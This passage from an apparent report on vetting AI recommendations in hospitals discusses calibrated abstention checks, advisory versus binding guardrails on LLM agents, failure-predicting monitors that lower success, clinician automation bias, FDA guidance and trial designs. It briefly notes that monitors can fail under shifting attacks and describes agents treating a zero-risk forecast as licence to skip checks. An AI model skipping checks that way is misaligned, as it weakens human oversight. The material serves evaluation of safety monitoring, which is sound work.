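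from the bottom, where n is the number of cases and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 cases and a limit of 5%, this is the 96th score. A new hallucinated action is equally likely to land in any of 101 positions in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 5/101, just under 5%.

This guarantee assumes that new cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the 100 examples. Attackers who change their methods would break that assumption, and an update to the model might too. The guarantee also covers only one set of proposals, but the system tries again each time it abstains. If the system produced five hallucinated proposals in a row and their scores were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 23%.

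The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of accepted actions that are wrong. Suppose 500 of 1,000 proposals are hallucinated, and 25 of them pass. If the model is so inconsistent that only 50 of the 500 sound proposals pass, 25 of the 75 accepted actions, or a third, will be wrong.

The calibration method works with any score, so a hospital could apply it to a score based on past outcomes. But the hospital would need at least 19 confirmed examples of harmful advice for a 5% limit, and at least 999 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. With fewer, the rule always abstains.

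Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets. Recovery took 12.02 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for the best of three general-purpose models, all now old. Part of that lead may come from the extra training the team gave its own model. The evidence for abstention is more direct, because removing that step raised the rate of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. The researchers measured recovery time in actions, not minutes, so the results leave out the time spent waiting for feedback, which could matter more than a few extra actions in a ransomware attack.

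### Advice or a veto

A hospital also has to decide whether doctors may ignore a verdict. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared advisory and binding warnings for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own. The warnings were forecasts from language models, not estimates from past records. In the advisory version, an agent could request a forecast and ignore it. In the binding version, software blocked actions with risky forecasts and sent them back to the agent for revision.

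The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for digital office tasks.

| Model | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, advisory | Safety, binding | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 85.15 |

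On the digital tasks, binding forecasts raised the safety score of all four models, while advisory ones lowered it for two. On simulated household tasks, binding forecasts raised the share of tasks completed safely for Gemini (from 20% to 33%) but lowered it for the other three models. Binding forecasts also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

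Some of the improvement in safety may have come from blocking actions, regardless of what was forecast. When the researchers reversed the content of Qwen's forecasts, its safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little has few chances to break rules. A hospital could overrate its check if it counted only the harmful actions stopped, so it should also count the sound actions that the check stopped.

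Zhao and colleagues also found agents treating forecasts as reassurance. In one case, an agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without further checks. A doctor could treat "accept" the same way, so it would be safer to word that verdict as "no sign of excess deaths among 3,500 similar patients".

### Accurate warnings can make results worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an AI agent was about to fail. The model rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. On a set of question-answering tasks, these interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% or less. Two other agents did no better with the interventions, and usually slightly worse.

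The researchers explain this with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures. If a share p of tasks would fail without intervention, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). Better predictions would not have helped much. Even if the software had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by just 4 to 8 points, because the agents often failed anyway.

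Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot before deployment, in which an operator runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention and estimates p, r and d. They tried this on simulated household tasks that their agents nearly always failed. In the pilot, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the failure rate p had to exceed 82% for the intervention to help. It was 89%, and the intervention raised one agent's success rate by 2.8 points in the full test. A pilot takes little effort and can detect a large harm, but it is imprecise. With so few successes in 50 tasks, the estimated disruption rate d depends on a handful of runs, which is one reason to require a safety margin, as the researchers advise.

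The same arithmetic applies to patients. Suppose 15% would do badly on the model's advice, the check saves 20% of those, and false alarms harm 5% of the rest. The share who do well then falls by 1.25 percentage points. If the other two rates stay the same, the check helps only when more than 20% of patients would otherwise do badly. A hospital can't measure these rates the way Vasudev and colleagues did, because it can't treat the same patient both with and without the check.

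*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) notes that a program can appear to predict coding agents' failures well just by recognising hard tasks. A medical check could likewise flag mainly the sickest patients, who often do badly whatever their doctors choose. The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

### What the reviewer needs to see

When a check refers a case, the reviewer needs enough information to disagree with it. For the norepinephrine estimate at the start of this section, an invented display might look like this:

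| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Number of cases | 212 patients who received norepinephrine within an hour, 340 who received fluids alone |
| Estimate | 2 points fewer deaths (from 10 fewer to 6 more) |
| Differences from this patient | This patient is 84; only 19 of the 552 were over 80 |
| Missing data | No kidney test for 31%; no record of deaths after discharge |
| Verdict | Refer, because the interval includes the 2-point threshold |

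The third row may matter most, because a reviewer who sees it knows that the estimate is mostly about younger people.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how software can meet that condition. It recommends describing the data well enough for doctors to judge whether it represents their patients, summarising how the developer validated the software, and pointing out missing or unexpected inputs. It also recommends putting the most relevant information first so that doctors are not overloaded.

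Some examples in the guidance resemble a historical check. A program that ranks cancer drugs by outcomes in past studies can qualify if, among other things, it gives the number of patients in each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression doesn't qualify because it omits the full study reports and the closest matches. Even a program trained on 100,000 mammography cases doesn't qualify, partly because doctors can't tell which variables influenced its recommendations.

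The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. So a check on early vasopressors would probably count as a medical device, however good its display. In August, FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency's discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be.

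Doctors may accept a wrong recommendation even when they are free to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong, so the figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

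Training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors from flawed advice either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those offered flawed advice from ChatGPT reasoned significantly worse than those offered correct advice.

Explanations have mixed effects. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found, using written radiology cases, that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct a model's errors. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify, which is a reason to let reviewers open the individual past cases.

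A warning specific to the case seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one with 72 physicians, who assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was deliberately wrong in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the benchmark figure. Warnings were also often justified in the trial, because half of the advice was wrong. But in the example of 1,000 recommendations, 95 of the 135 flags are false alarms, so doctors might soon learn to ignore the flags.

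### Silent running and randomised trials

Before using a check to guide decisions, a hospital can run it silently, logging a verdict on every recommendation without showing it to doctors. From the log, the hospital can learn how often the check abstains, how many actions it would stop, and whether its verdicts arrive in time to be useful. Because nobody acts on the verdicts, they can't yet distort the records that the check will use later.

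The log should store the model's original recommendation, before a doctor or another program changes it. In an example from Samani and Atkeson, 40 of GPT-4's 100 initial plans were valid, but 88 were valid after a separate program found errors and GPT-4 revised its plans. A log of only the final plans would have made GPT-4 look much more reliable on its own than it was.

Silent running also takes time, because a hospital needs about 60 harmful recommendations to estimate an 80% catch rate to within 10 percentage points. If 5% of recommendations are harmful, it must collect about 1,200 in total. Clinicians who have not seen the verdicts would have to judge which recommendations were harmful, since the records contain outcomes only for the actions that doctors took. The hospital still couldn't learn from silent running whether doctors would heed the warnings.

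A randomised trial can test the whole system, including the doctors. In the Wisconsin court study, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk score, and a hospital could similarly randomise whether doctors see the check's verdict. The main outcome should be what happens to patients, not how often doctors agree with the verdict.

Such a trial may have to be very large. Suppose that following a harmful recommendation raises a patient's risk of death from 10% to 30%, that doctors act on half of the flags, and that wrongly stopping a recommendation causes no deaths. The check then prevents four deaths in the example of 1,000 recommendations, lowering the death rate from 11% to 10.6%. A trial would need about 94,000 patients in each group to detect this difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula used earlier.

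A more efficient design runs the check on everyone but randomises only the flagged cases, showing the flag to the doctor in half of them. The trial would then compare death rates of 15.9% and 13.0%, which requires about 2,200 patients in each group. To find them, the hospital would have to check about 33,000 recommendations, compared with the 189,000 patients in the larger trial. Doctors who see some flags may change how they treat other patients, which would make the check look less useful than it is. Randomising whole clinics would reduce that problem but require more patients. An ethics committee would probably not let a hospital hide a flag backed by strong evidence of extra deaths, so this design best suits cases in which the interval includes the threshold.
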